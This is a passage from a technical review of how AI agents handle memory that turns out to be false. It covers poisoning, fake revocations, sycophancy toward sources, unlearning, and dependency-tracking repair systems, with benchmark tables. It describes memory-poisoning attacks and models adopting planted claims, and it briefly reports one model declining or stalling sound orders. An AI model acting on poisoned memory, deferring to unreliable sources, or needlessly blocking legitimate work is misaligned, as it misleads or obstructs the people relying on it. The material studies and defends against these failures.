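| Surviving alternative | Keep the action if another route still supports it | 68–76% |
| Delegated permission | Withdraw it with its parent, unless it was issued independently | 30–34% |
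| Prohibited pair | Narrow the later of two actions that are allowed only separately | 61–78% |
| Chain with an alternative | Follow the failure, but notice the surviving route | 49–64% |
| Permission delegated twice | Apply the delegation rule at both levels | 34–36% |
| Prohibited set of three | Narrow the third action | 66–79% |

When a poorly verified sender tells the model to stop or revokes a permission, the policy requires the model to obey. When such a sender grants a permission, the model must ignore the message and report it. This rule makes sense if an unnecessary pause does less harm than an unauthorised order. But an attacker could send fake revocations to delay legitimate work, and Abouzahra acknowledges that the experiment doesn't measure this harm.

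The leniency towards revocations does not extend to evidence. If someone alleges in an unverified letter that A's certificate is a forgery, the model should report the letter but keep the order in place. A repair can lift a suspension only if it comes from a verified sender and addresses the event that caused the suspension. For instance, a new certificate can't restore a cancelled budget.

Abouzahra ran 350 scenarios on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with three versions of the prompt, for 3,150 episodes. The main measure is withdrawal recall, the share of newly blocked actions that the model withdrew, and it never exceeded 0.06. With one of the prompts, Llama withdrew none of the 754 actions it should have withdrawn. Qwen2.5-3B withdrew 33 but also withdrew 39 that it should have left alone. The model made every choice correctly and reported every illegitimate message on time in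 only one episode.

The two Qwen models failed differently. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama mostly went ahead with actions, and each proposed at least one forbidden action in 78% to 95% of episodes. Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 31% to 50%, mainly because it more often asked to verify an action or declined it. This caution prevents some bad orders but also delays sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B also handled unaffected actions less accurately than the other models.

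None of the models wrongly withdrew any of the 34 actions that a second route still supported. These high scores for surviving alternatives are misleading, because a model that almost never withdraws anything would pass the test even if it couldn't tell which actions were still supported. Adding a checklist to the prompt made little difference, perhaps because the prompt already explained the whole policy.

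The main limitation is that the models are small. They have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models, and Abouzahra ran them in a compressed form with at most 384 tokens per reply. Some of the errors may come from the long instructions and strict output format rather than from difficulty with withdrawal itself. The results are good evidence that such models shouldn't manage withdrawals unaided, but little evidence of how the strongest models would handle the same scenarios.

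A program can do this part instead. When Abouzahra replayed the same replies through a check that blocked every ineligible action, no violations got through. The check had perfect information about the scenario, which a real system would lack. The Tether experiment by Wang and colleagues was more realistic in this respect because a model had to record the links. The agent still made almost no mistakes when the record was complete.

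### What training fixed and broke

Models can learn to withdraw more often. In a follow-up, *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), Abouzahra fine-tuned four versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each on correct choices from 3,000 purchasing scenarios. One version was trained on the original scenarios. The other three were trained on an expanded set that added surviving alternatives, both kinds of delegated permission and more cases for narrowing. These three differed from one another only in their system prompts.

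Withdrawal recall rose to between 0.46 and 0.86, and the share of correct choices rose from about half to between 77% and 92%. The table shows the results on 100 scenarios whose patterns Abouzahra had kept out of the training scenarios, though the expanded set taught some of the same ideas.

| Behaviour | Before training | Original training set | Expanded training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked actions withdrawn, of 188 | 6 | 88 | 125–161 |
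| Actions wrongly withdrawn despite a surviving alternative, of 34 | 0 | 26 | 0–1 |
| Actions withdrawn when their delegated permission fell, of 55 | 0 | 13 | 26–41 |
| Actions kept because their permission was independent, of 18 | 14 | 12 | 6–9 |
| Prohibited pairs handled correctly, of 19 | 5 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Fake permissions reported, of 67 | 46 | 0 | 0 |

The second row covers the case of the forged certificate and the honest register. After training on the original set, the model usually withdrew the action, even though its prompt stated the rule and gave an example. It may have learned to withdraw anything that mentions a failed premise. Adding training examples with surviving alternatives seems to have fixed this, but the expanded set differed in several other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

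Even the better-trained versions kept fewer independent permissions than the untrained model did. They seem to have become more likely to withdraw permissions without learning to distinguish the two kinds. Prohibited combinations were missing from both training sets, and the models got worse at handling them. All four versions also stopped reporting fake permissions, and Abouzahra does not know why. About a quarter of the training examples included such a report.

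The size of the gain is uncertain because each trained version comes from a single training run, and the untrained model ran in a more heavily compressed form than the trained ones. The specific failures still matter to anyone who trains an agent this way, because overall accuracy would have hidden them. The version trained on the original scenarios made 79% of its choices correctly on these patterns, yet it withdrew most of the actions that still had support.

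### Larger models and outdated beliefs

The STALE benchmark by Chao and colleagues includes larger models, but in its scenarios the new information shows that an old belief no longer holds, instead of merely removing a reason for it. The 400 scenarios each contain an old remark and a later one that undermines it, such as a daily cycling commute and a broken leg. The researchers hid the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three kinds of question:

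- Does the user still cycle to work?
- Since the user cycles every day, can you write a bicycle maintenance plan?
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the share of acceptable responses. The number before each slash is for cases where the remarks concern the same attribute (two cities of residence, for example), and the number after it is for cases where a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another.

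| System | Direct question | Question that assumes the old belief | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem with GPT-4o-mini | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
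| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually say that a belief was out of date, but it often went along with questions that assumed the belief was still true. An operator who checks a repair by asking "Is A still certified?" could therefore get the right answer from an agent that would still comply with "Place the usual order with our certified supplier A". Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 date from early 2026, so newer models may do better.

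Chao and colleagues looked for the cause in LightMem, a system that stores memories outside the model. For the first two kinds of question, its search returned the new remark 77.5% of the time, but it usually also returned the old remark and ranked it higher. LightMem could have settled the conflict earlier in the 60.5% of cases where the old remark was among the three closest memories when the new one arrived, but it classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

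CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, settles such conflicts before storing the new information. A model checks related parts of the memory, so news of an injury leads it to check travel habits. It then keeps each old belief, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current state as unknown. When a question comes in, the system blocks any premise it has marked as stale. Without CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini failed every question that assumed an old belief. With it, overall accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68%.

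On ordinary requests, however, CUPMEM succeeded only 32% and 43% of the time, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. Marking a record as stale stops the agent from relying on it, but the agent still has to work out how the change affects its next plan. If a certificate is forged, for example, the agent might need to find another supplier or ask A for a genuine document.

### How much a source's stated reliability matters

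Whether a model withdraws a conclusion also depends on how much weight it gives its sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four frontier models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer. They varied only who endorsed it or how often that source had supposedly been right before (20%, 50% or 90% of the time).

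The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. They followed experts, textbooks and search tools more than the user, and the user more than an unnamed friend. When the user and a trusted source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Results from a lookup tool were especially persuasive, which is a risk if an attacker controls what the tool returns.

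Frontier models therefore respond to information about reliability when it arrives with the claim. But these experiments did not test whether models respond when they learn later that a source they trusted was unreliable. An agent that learns of the forgery only after trusting the certificate may keep the preference it formed, even if it would have discounted the certificate had it known from the start.

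A correction is another claim in the context window, so a model that is hard to mislead may also be hard to correct. Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 was also much less likely to follow a credible source (27% against 98%), even when the source was right and its first answer was wrong.

Shapira and colleagues found evidence in two smaller open models that agreeing with a user's mistakes and accepting valid corrections share a cause. In each model, they set to zero 1,000 weights chosen to make it less likely to agree with mistakes. The models then also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed much the same. Developers who train an agent to resist planted claims should therefore check that it still accepts an operator's notice that a record is false.

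### When the claim is in the model's weights

Cleaning the memory may not be enough if the model learned the claim in training. Scientific papers are a useful test because journals publicly retract some of them. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models on 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models were given each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted.

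The models could not search the web. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly said "not retracted" for 82% of the papers, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B for 88%. When a model recognised a retraction, it usually got the details wrong. The models often explained that the abstract mentioned no retraction, as if they were using only the text they had been given. They very rarely called a sound paper retracted. An agent that can search would do better to look up a paper's status than to rely on its model's memory.

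Machine unlearning tries to remove a claim by changing the model's parameters. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained a model to forget the answers to one set, and tested it on both. If unlearning removed the claims themselves, the model should fail both sets. The table shows the share of exact answers before and after unlearning for 141 claims from retracted papers, along with the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

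| Model and method | Questions used for unlearning | Other questions about the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, gradient difference | 88% → 45% | 85% → 78% | 59% → 59% |
| OLMo-3-7B, preference-based | 88% → 63% | 85% → 75% | 59% → 55% |
| Llama-3-8B, gradient difference | 85% → 68% | 76% → 75% | 65% → 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, preference-based | 85% → 33% | 76% → 13% | 65% → 51% |

In three of the four rows, the model forgot mainly the questions used for unlearning. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular wordings. In the last row, the forgetting did carry over to the other questions, but the model also lost a good deal of unrelated knowledge, so the method may have damaged the model broadly instead of removing the claims.

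Another approach is to train the model on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, after first training models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They measured both the models' direct answers and the outcome of a decision that depended on their answers. In their game, a program shows eight cities, asks the model seven yes-or-no questions (for example, whether the capital of France is one of four named cities) and picks the city that best fits the answers.

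In one experiment, researchers trained a model on data in which false statements about capitals replaced the true ones, then trained it on the correct capitals. The model then preferred the correct capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, so it would have passed an ordinary check. But in the game, the program picked the correct city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A model that received the same corrective training but had never seen the false statements scored 88.4%.

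Most of the wrong picks were not the planted capital, so the old belief does not explain most of the errors. Training the model on false statements and then correcting them seems to have left it unable to use the fact reliably. This result comes from three runs of one model, and it depended on how the false statements entered the data. When the researchers added them alongside the true ones, accuracy in the game after correction was still 82.7%. Further training without the false statements did not make the model forget them.

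Tian and Rizoiu also trained a model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, but only 24 faced charges of lighting them deliberately. After training on the posts, the model wrote about arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions. Only 7 of those 15 accounts gave the number 183, so a search for the number would have missed the other 8.

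Tian and Rizoiu relate this to research on people, including Johnson and Seifert's, which finds that causal explanations are especially hard to dislodge. Asking the factory's agent "Is A certified?" is therefore too narrow a test if the model itself may have learned the claim. The operator should also have the agent start with an empty memory and choose between suppliers, then check whether it still favours A without support from the current documents. An attacker could also plant the claim again, which is a separate risk.

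## Repair by withdrawal: guarantees and tests when derivations are recorded

Small models rarely withdraw a conclusion when told that its support has failed. Software can do this for them if it has recorded what each stored item was derived from. When a source fails, the software traces every item derived from it, directly or indirectly, and takes them all out of use before trying to rebuild any.

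### Withdraw first, rebuild later

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for an agent's records, cached tool results, summaries and skills. The system stores two kinds of links. Influence links are the arrows of a derivation graph. The other links connect items with related meanings and are used only for search. A repair follows only influence links, so a note about another certified supplier stays in use even if its wording is similar.

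A repair starts when someone reports that an item needs deleting or correcting, or that a tool has changed so that stored procedures no longer fit it. MemoRepair then works through these steps:

1. Find the affected set, meaning the bad items and everything reachable from them through influence links.
2. Withdraw the whole set, so that the agent can't retrieve any of it.
3. Work out how to rebuild each derived item from what remains. Software can rerun a fixed computation, and a model can rewrite a summary or procedure. An item without enough surviving support stays out.
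4. Choose which of the possible replacements are worth their cost.
5. Build the chosen replacements in order, starting with those that others need, and test each one.
6. Return a replacement to use only if it passes its test and every replacement it needs has returned too.

In the supplier example, withdrawing the forged document also withdraws "A is certified" and "A is the preferred supplier", even if a genuine register also lists A. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have left the certification in place. MemoRepair removes it and may later add a new record made from the register alone. In the meantime, the agent can't use a conclusion that was sound all along. But the new record contains nothing from the forgery, whereas the old one might have included, say, an expiry date that appeared only in the forged document.

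The order of the steps also matters. When Zhao and colleagues let the agent keep using the affected items during the repair, the repair took about half as long, but all of them stayed available to the agent until it was finished.

### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding takes computation, and some items are hardly worth it. MemoRepair gives each candidate *i* a value *wᵢ* and a cost *cᵢ*, and a number λ sets how heavily cost counts. It then picks the set of candidates with the highest total of

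*wᵢ* − λ*cᵢ*

on the condition that if it picks an item, it also picks every withdrawn item that the replacement needs. It can't pick an item that is impossible to rebuild.

Suppose the software has withdrawn four items and λ is 0.5. The values and costs here are invented.

| Withdrawn item | What its replacement needs | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A is certified" | Only the register | 2 | 6 | −1 |
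| "A is the preferred supplier" | The certification | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| Quarterly supplier report | The preference | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| Spending forecast | The report | 2 | 2 | +1 |

The best choice is to rebuild the certification and the preference and leave out the report and the forecast. The certification isn't worth rebuilding on its own, but the preference depends on it, and together they have a net value of 1. Adding the report and the forecast lowers the total to 0.

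With four items, one can simply try every combination. For larger sets, Zhao and colleagues use a known method that turns the choice into a minimum-cut problem. Picture a network of pipes between a source and a drain:

- A pipe runs from the source to each item with a positive net value, and its capacity equals that value. The preference gets a pipe of 2 and the forecast a pipe of 1.
- A pipe runs from each item with a negative net value to the drain, with a capacity equal to the loss. The certification gets a pipe of 1 and the report a pipe of 2.
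- A pipe too large to cut runs from each item to whatever it needs.

The goal is to stop all flow from source to drain by cutting pipes with the lowest total capacity. Cutting a pipe from the source means giving up that item's gain, and cutting one to the drain means accepting that item's loss. The smallest cut here removes the forecast's pipe and the certification's pipe, for a total of 2. The preference and the certification should be rebuilt because the source still connects to the preference and, through it, to the certification. Subtracting the cut of 2 from the total possible gain of 3 leaves 1, the same answer as before.

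This quickly gives an exact solution for any chosen λ. At λ = 0 the system rebuilds everything it can, and at a very high λ it rebuilds nothing. The problem is much harder in general if the operator sets a fixed budget instead. The solution is also only as good as the values and costs, which somebody has to supply.

### Zero exposure by design

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on ToolBench, in which agents call online tools, and on MemoryArena, in which agents with memory work through long tasks. They gave MemoRepair a complete record of influence links and ran six existing memory systems, including Mem0, A-MEM and Graphiti, on the same events. The existing systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in service, and 92.4% to 99.7% of the agents' later actions used invalidated information. With MemoRepair, both figures were 0%.

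The 0% follows from the design. If the record contains every link and the software withdraws everything the links reach, nothing affected can remain in service. A method that withdraws the same items and rebuilds none of them also scores 0%. The six other systems have no function for withdrawing dependent items, so the comparison mainly confirms that they need one.

The experiments are more informative about how many items return to use. The table gives this as a share of the rebuildable items. Costs are relative to "Everything possible", which means attempting every replacement. The greedy method picks items by their ratio of value to cost.

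| Benchmark | What happened to the source | Everything possible | MemoRepair | Greedy choice | MemoRepair's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Deleted | 24.6% | 22.4% | 20.3% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench | Corrected | 48.8% | 45.1% | 41.2% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench | Tool changed | 38.7% | 36.5% | 31.4% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena | Deleted | 5.5% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena | Corrected | 35.6% | 33.1% | 28.6% | 0.76 |
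| MemoryArena | Tool changed | 18.4% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 0.64 |

On ToolBench, MemoRepair made 91.1% to 94.3% of the replacements that exhaustive repair made, at 57% to 66% of the cost. The greedy method recovered fewer items than MemoRepair and cost more in all six rows of results, so the minimum cut seems worth using.

Most items never returned, however, even when the system attempted every replacement. The deletion rows are the relevant ones for a forged certificate, since it has no true version to replace it. On MemoryArena, only about one rebuildable item in twenty returned after a deletion, because most derived items could not be computed without the deleted one. An operator who uses this kind of repair can expect to lose a good deal of memory along with the poison.

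Zhao and colleagues also report a task score, but they calculate it from the state of the memory rather than from the number of tasks finished. Each affected item without a replacement lowers a task's score, and the penalty is 50% larger if the old version is still in service. Doing nothing therefore scores worse than deleting everything. MemoRepair scored between 0.2 and 1.4 points out of 100 higher than deleting everything, but this difference doesn't show whether agents did better work.

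Zhao and colleagues also tested a skill stored as trained weights and found that the agent needed both withdrawal and unlearning. After withdrawal alone, the skill depended on the invalid data nearly as much as before. After unlearning alone, 83.4% of later actions used stale information because the stored records were still available.

### When the replacement is wrong

A test can let a bad replacement through. In the MemoRepair experiments, checking only a replacement's format gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only whether it worked on a set of tasks gave 29.8%. The full set of checks let no bad replacements through, but Zhao and colleagues caution that a replacement can pass every check and still be wrong in some later situation.

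*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) measures this problem separately from the problem of noticing a change. Its benchmark simulates a year of one person's emails, calendar entries, contacts and tasks, from which a memory derives 48 items. Of these, 42 can be read from the records, such as a contact's employer. The other six follow from the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" are people with at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. The researchers then revise records, delete them or change a definition.

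For the items whose correct value has changed, accuracy splits into three parts:

accuracy = (1 − *m*) × *r* + *m* × *a*

Here *m* is the share of changes that the memory missed, *r* is the share of rebuilt items that are right, and *a* is the accuracy of the items the memory didn't withdraw. Catching every change instead of none therefore improves accuracy by *r* − *a*, which is close to zero if the model rebuilds badly.

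After a definition changed, Qwen3.5-9B got 7.5% of the affected definition items right with a memory that missed every change, and 6.7% with a memory that caught nearly every change and had the model derive the items again. When fixed rules computed the values instead, all of the items were right with the second memory. Across four open models, none rebuilt more than 25% of these items correctly, while the fixed rules got at least 91% right.

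Stronger models can do much better: Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% when given every relevant record, though it had to read up to 44,357 tokens for one value. Having the model write a program for each definition and running it on the records takes less compute. After a change of definition, programs by Qwen3.5-9B recovered most of the difference. After a deletion, however, they scored 15 points lower than the model itself on items read directly from records, mostly because they returned values for deleted records.

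For the factory, a model can probably rebuild "A is certified" from one register entry. It is less likely to rebuild "our three most punctual suppliers" correctly from hundreds of delivery records, so the list of suppliers should come from a program that checks whether each record still exists.

### MemTX: a check before each irreversible action

MemoRepair repairs memory after a source fails. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is also meant to prevent agents from acting on information too early, particularly when several agents share one memory. It starts from the premise that writing information to memory shouldn't be enough to make it a belief that other agents can act on.

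An agent first stages a note, which is then "tentative". To commit it, MemTX checks four things:

- The agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, unless the source has an authority score of at least 0.9.
- The note is valid at the present time.
- It doesn't conflict with a committed note about the same attribute. If it does, rules based on timing and authority decide which one stands.
- None of the items it was made from is awaiting withdrawal.

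MemTX runs a second check before any irreversible tool call, such as a payment. It blocks the call while any agent has a tentative note outstanding. For example, if one agent has staged "A is certified" without committing it, another agent can't pay A yet. The stricter form of the check also requires at least one note that has passed the checks at the highest risk level.

These checks might not stop the forged certificate. If it arrived through a tool with high authority, the agent could commit the certification and pay for the order. When someone exposes the forgery, MemTX follows the links forward from it. It permanently revokes beliefs and quarantines summaries, profiles and shared copies so that the agent can rebuild them from surviving sources. It logs that someone must undo each reversible action and lists irreversible ones as leaked effects, but it doesn't cancel the order.

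MemTX revokes "A is certified" even when the register supports it, so the agent would have to re-enter the claim and cite the register. Like MemoRepair, MemTX errs on the side of withdrawing too much and rebuilding.

### What the 5.5 million states cover

Li and colleagues used a program to check that MemTX runs an irreversible action exactly when the gate's conditions hold, that a withdrawal deactivates every recorded descendant, and that no active belief has a revoked ancestor. The program went through every state that the system can reach in ten steps with four records and three simultaneous transactions. To keep the number of states manageable, it used only two of the four risk levels and two of the six item types. It found no violation in 5,530,160 states. A further 10,000 random runs covered all the levels and types.

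The check ran on the actual code and exposed a bug in which aborting a transaction failed to withdraw some dependent items. Within its limits, it is stronger than a sample of tests because it covers every state. But it proves nothing about larger stores or longer sequences, and it assumes the recorded links are correct. The gate's guarantee is also limited. Its strict form requires one note that has passed the checks, but that note may have nothing to do with the action. For example, a valid note about the factory's delivery address could satisfy the gate before a payment to A.

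Li and colleagues also tested whether MemTX helps real models, using two sets of cases. The first has 60 traps and 30 controls in which the agent should go ahead, so a system can't score well by blocking everything. The second has 56 harder cases that combine several faults. The table compares MemTX with the best of eight rival methods for each model.

| Model | 90 cases: MemTX | 90 cases: best rival | 56 cases: MemTX | 56 cases: best rival |
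|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96% | 82% | 88% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81% | 68% | 52% | 45% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 94% | 83% | 89% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 81% | 91% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 93% | 77% |

With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, MemTX and a rival were statistically tied on the first set, but MemTX did better on the harder cases and on 24 simulated refund decisions. It led to no wrong refunds with any model, while every rival led to some.

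These results are good evidence that the design handles the faults it was built for. However, the researchers wrote the cases themselves and made each family of hard cases depend on one part of MemTX, so a competing system without that part was bound to fail those cases. The main results also cover only the weaker form of the gate.

Without the withdrawal of dependent items, scores on the first set fell by about 11 percentage points. Treating all item types the same did not change the scores, so the benefit of treating them differently is the log of what still needs to be undone. An operator would want that log, but the tests can't measure how useful it is.

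### Who supplies the links

MemoRepair and MemTX need someone to declare the links, whereas in Tether a model records them. Whenever the agent consults its memory, Tether's software marks a passed check as unsettled if anything the check depends on has failed. The agent can then run the check again.

In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent with Tether published 0.3% of the items whose failure lay upstream, compared with 62% for the same memory without links. The Tether agent ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every stored result after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks, a rough measure of what selective withdrawal saves. These tests had no attacker, and every record was true when the agent wrote it.

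Tether recomputes its withdrawals each time instead of saving them. Saving them in the store raised the rate of unsafe publications from 0.3% to 2.0%, partly because the model later read the altered values as if someone had stated them. The rate was 2.6% when the agent was shown the relevant links and left to draw the conclusion itself. So the software should follow the links and keep its result separate from the original record.

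Wang and colleagues tested *PACMI*, where people supply the links, on 300 questions. It made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best rival. Most of this advantage came from a step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without that step, PACMI made 50 errors on the 100 questions of this kind. Turning off the withdrawal of dependent memories raised total errors only from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057).

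Withdrawal may still be important despite the small effect. Each case had only six memories, and the model saw up to five entries, nearly always including the new evidence, so it could usually work out what had changed. In a larger store, the evidence might not appear next to the conclusion it undermines. Tether was tested in this situation.

The PACMI experiments also support keeping old records. PACMI answered every question about the past correctly, while a method that had a model rewrite outdated memories in place answered only 42% correctly.

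### When links are missing

The guarantees above hold only for recorded links. Two of the studies removed links at random to see what would happen.

| Links removed | MemoRepair: affected items left in service | Tether: failing items published |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | not tested |
| 1% | 17.7% | not tested |
| 2% | 34.2% | not tested |
| 5% | 61.8% | 5.8% |
| 10% | not tested | 10.5% |
| 20% | not tested | 21.2% |

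The columns measure different things, but the contrast at 5% is still striking. The length of the chains probably explains much of it. If the software has to follow *d* links to reach an item, and each is missing with probability *p*, it fails to reach the item with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*

Wang and colleagues found that this formula, multiplied by the error rate without any links, roughly predicts Tether's results, where most chains were only a few links long. The MemoRepair results look like those of much longer chains. With *d* = 19, the formula gives 9%, 17%, 32% and 62%, close to the four measured values. Real derivation graphs have branches and alternative routes, so 19 isn't a literal chain length. An agent that keeps building on its own conclusions needs a nearly perfect record, since even a record with 99% of the links left more than a sixth of the affected items in use.

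Removing links at random is also a lenient test, because agents tend to omit links in particular situations. In one group of MemTX cases, an agent copies private information into a shared summary and then acts on the summary. Every method failed all of these cases with every model. MemTX can block the copy if the agent declares the information's source, but even GPT-5.5 copied it without declaring the source. An agent that paraphrases a forged certificate without naming it would also leave the link unrecorded.

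A conclusion can depend on records that don't exist yet when the agent writes it, so the agent can't link to them. Xu and colleagues tested a memory system that tracked only the records the model had cited. It missed 16.9% of the changed items after records were revised and 32.4% after a definition changed. Most of the misses involved new records that the definition now covered, or old ones that had dropped out of its time window. For the factory, the conclusion "no supplier has failed an inspection" may cite ten good reports. If an eleventh report shows a failure, the conclusion becomes false, but none of the ten cited reports changes. The software therefore has to record what the agent searched as well as what it found.

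An operator can also lose the links when moving the memory to another product. In the same study, a copy exported with its dependency information worked as well as the original, but a copy exported without it detected no later changes.

Spurious links do less damage to safety. In Tether, adding false links equal to 20% of the recorded ones left the rate of unsafe publications about the same but doubled the number of checks per unaffected item, from 0.15 to 0.30. So when a developer isn't sure whether one item influenced another, recording the link is usually better. This adds little work when the agent can simply repeat a check. The drawback is larger in a system like MemoRepair, where many withdrawn items never return.

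If the record has known gaps, repeating the checks may be better than relying on its links. When users mentioned dependencies only after the check, agents using Tether published 22% of the items that failed because of an upstream problem. With A-Mem and Graphiti, the figure was 2% to 3%, because the agents rarely relied on those memories and rechecked nearly everything. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent that must not publish a single bad item should also repeat its checks.

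### Repair without a derivation record

Many existing stores have no links. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a method called DREAM that looks for unusual records and gradually makes them harder to retrieve. Agents commonly search memory by turning each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding. DREAM adds a little random noise to each embedding and calculates a stability score from three parts:

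- how similar the noisy embedding is to the original
- how much closer it is to the original than to the average of the whole store
- a "coherence" value

When a record's score is far enough below the average, DREAM treats it as suspect and lowers its weight. The search multiplies similarity by this weight, so the record ranks lower in the results. The record stays in the store, and its weight can recover if it later seems stable and useful, so wrongly lowering a record's weight is easier to reverse than wrongly deleting it.

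DREAM worked well in most tests. With it, a hospital-records agent running GPT-5.4-mini retrieved the poison in 2% of AgentPoison attacks, down from 100%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 71% to 85%. MINJA's success rate fell from 91% to 2%. The results were less clear on a set of general-knowledge questions, where MINJA still succeeded 12% of the time. Having a language model audit the memory instead brought this to zero, but the agent answered more ordinary questions correctly with DREAM.

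The score's success is hard to explain. The coherence value is calculated only from the first part, so it adds no new measurement. On the hospital agent, either of the first two parts used alone reduced retrieval of the poison to between 2% and 4%, but using both left it at 82%. This odd result suggests that success depends heavily on the settings, so operators would need to test the method on their own stores.

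Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the records are poisoned. They also look for records with unusual embeddings, not records from a bad source. "A is certified" may look just like the factory's notes about other suppliers, and a preference derived from it may look even more ordinary. DREAM could reduce the influence of crude poison in an old store while investigators look for the source, but it can't identify the conclusions derived from that source.

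## Repair by rerunning: experiments that roll back and redo affected work

MemoRepair and MemTX withdraw stored records, but by the time someone finds a bad record, the agent may already have used it to produce claims, tool calls and an answer that also need correcting. One way to correct them is to roll the task back to where the bad record came in and run it again from there. A rerun that misses some of the affected work leaves errors in place, but redoing everything repeats a lot of sound work.

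In August 2026, the rollback study by Wang and colleagues introduced dependency-guided rollback repair, which tries to rerun only the steps needed for the answer. It starts from a list of faulty memories and a log of the failed task. The log must show what each step used, so the method works only with agents whose software records this as they run.

### One refund question in five stages

In one test case, a customer asks a support agent for an order's status and refund window. Using the latest summary in memory, the agent replies that the order has shipped and the window is 45 days. An earlier summary had the correct figure, 30 days, but the agent introduced the error when it updated that summary.

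The repair begins by building a graph from the log. The nodes are the customer's messages, the memories and the steps of the task, such as reading a memory, making a claim, calling a tool or answering. Arrows show which item cited, supported, produced or replaced another. The graph also records the order of the steps, but the search for affected items does not use this order.

Next, the software traces what the fault affected. It goes back from the faulty summary to the update that wrote it, then follows the arrows forward. In this case it reaches 21 items: 5 memories, 4 memory reads, 4 claims, 4 answers, 3 memory writes and the update itself.

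In the third stage, an item can stay if it has independent support, meaning that some of its evidence comes from outside the affected set. The update and four of the five memories have such support, but the later claims and answers don't.

Fixed rules then produce a plan. Under this plan, the software deletes the faulty summary and reruns the update, even though the update passed the support check, because the store needs a correct replacement. It also reruns the unsupported steps that lead to the last answer. It marks other unsupported steps as invalid without rerunning them and leaves earlier answers unchanged, so the operator would have to check separately whether the agent had already told the customer anything wrong.

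Finally, the agent reruns the chosen steps in their original order, without seeing the invalid claims. Rerunning the update produces a summary with the 30-day figure, and the agent answers correctly.

Sometimes the repair has to call a tool again. In a shopping case, a poisoned memory listed one store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended another store at $66.95. The method deleted the false price and reran the price comparison, which ranked the first store first again. Every competing method failed this case, including one that deleted the poisoned price but didn't obtain a corrected comparison.

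### Right once, wrong again

Wang and colleagues built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The main fault was a poisoned record in 42 cases, a drifted summary in 40, a stale record in 34 and another user's record in 34. A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained all the expected facts and none of the false ones. To measure recurrence, the researchers loaded the repaired memory of each recovered case into a fresh agent and asked the last question again.

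The table includes two competing methods that also rerun part of the task. In one, a language model judge reads a condensed record of the failure and writes the repair plan. The other, adapted from a debugging method called AgentTrace, picks the step most likely to have caused the error and reruns from there without cleaning the memory. The "right both times" column combines the two columns before it and is approximate, because the recurrence rate omits cases that the researchers couldn't score.

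| Repair | Recovered | Recurrence among recovered cases | Right both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| AgentTrace-style rerun | 60.7% | 34.1% | 40% | 4.7 |
| Model as judge | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Dependency-guided, rerunning nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

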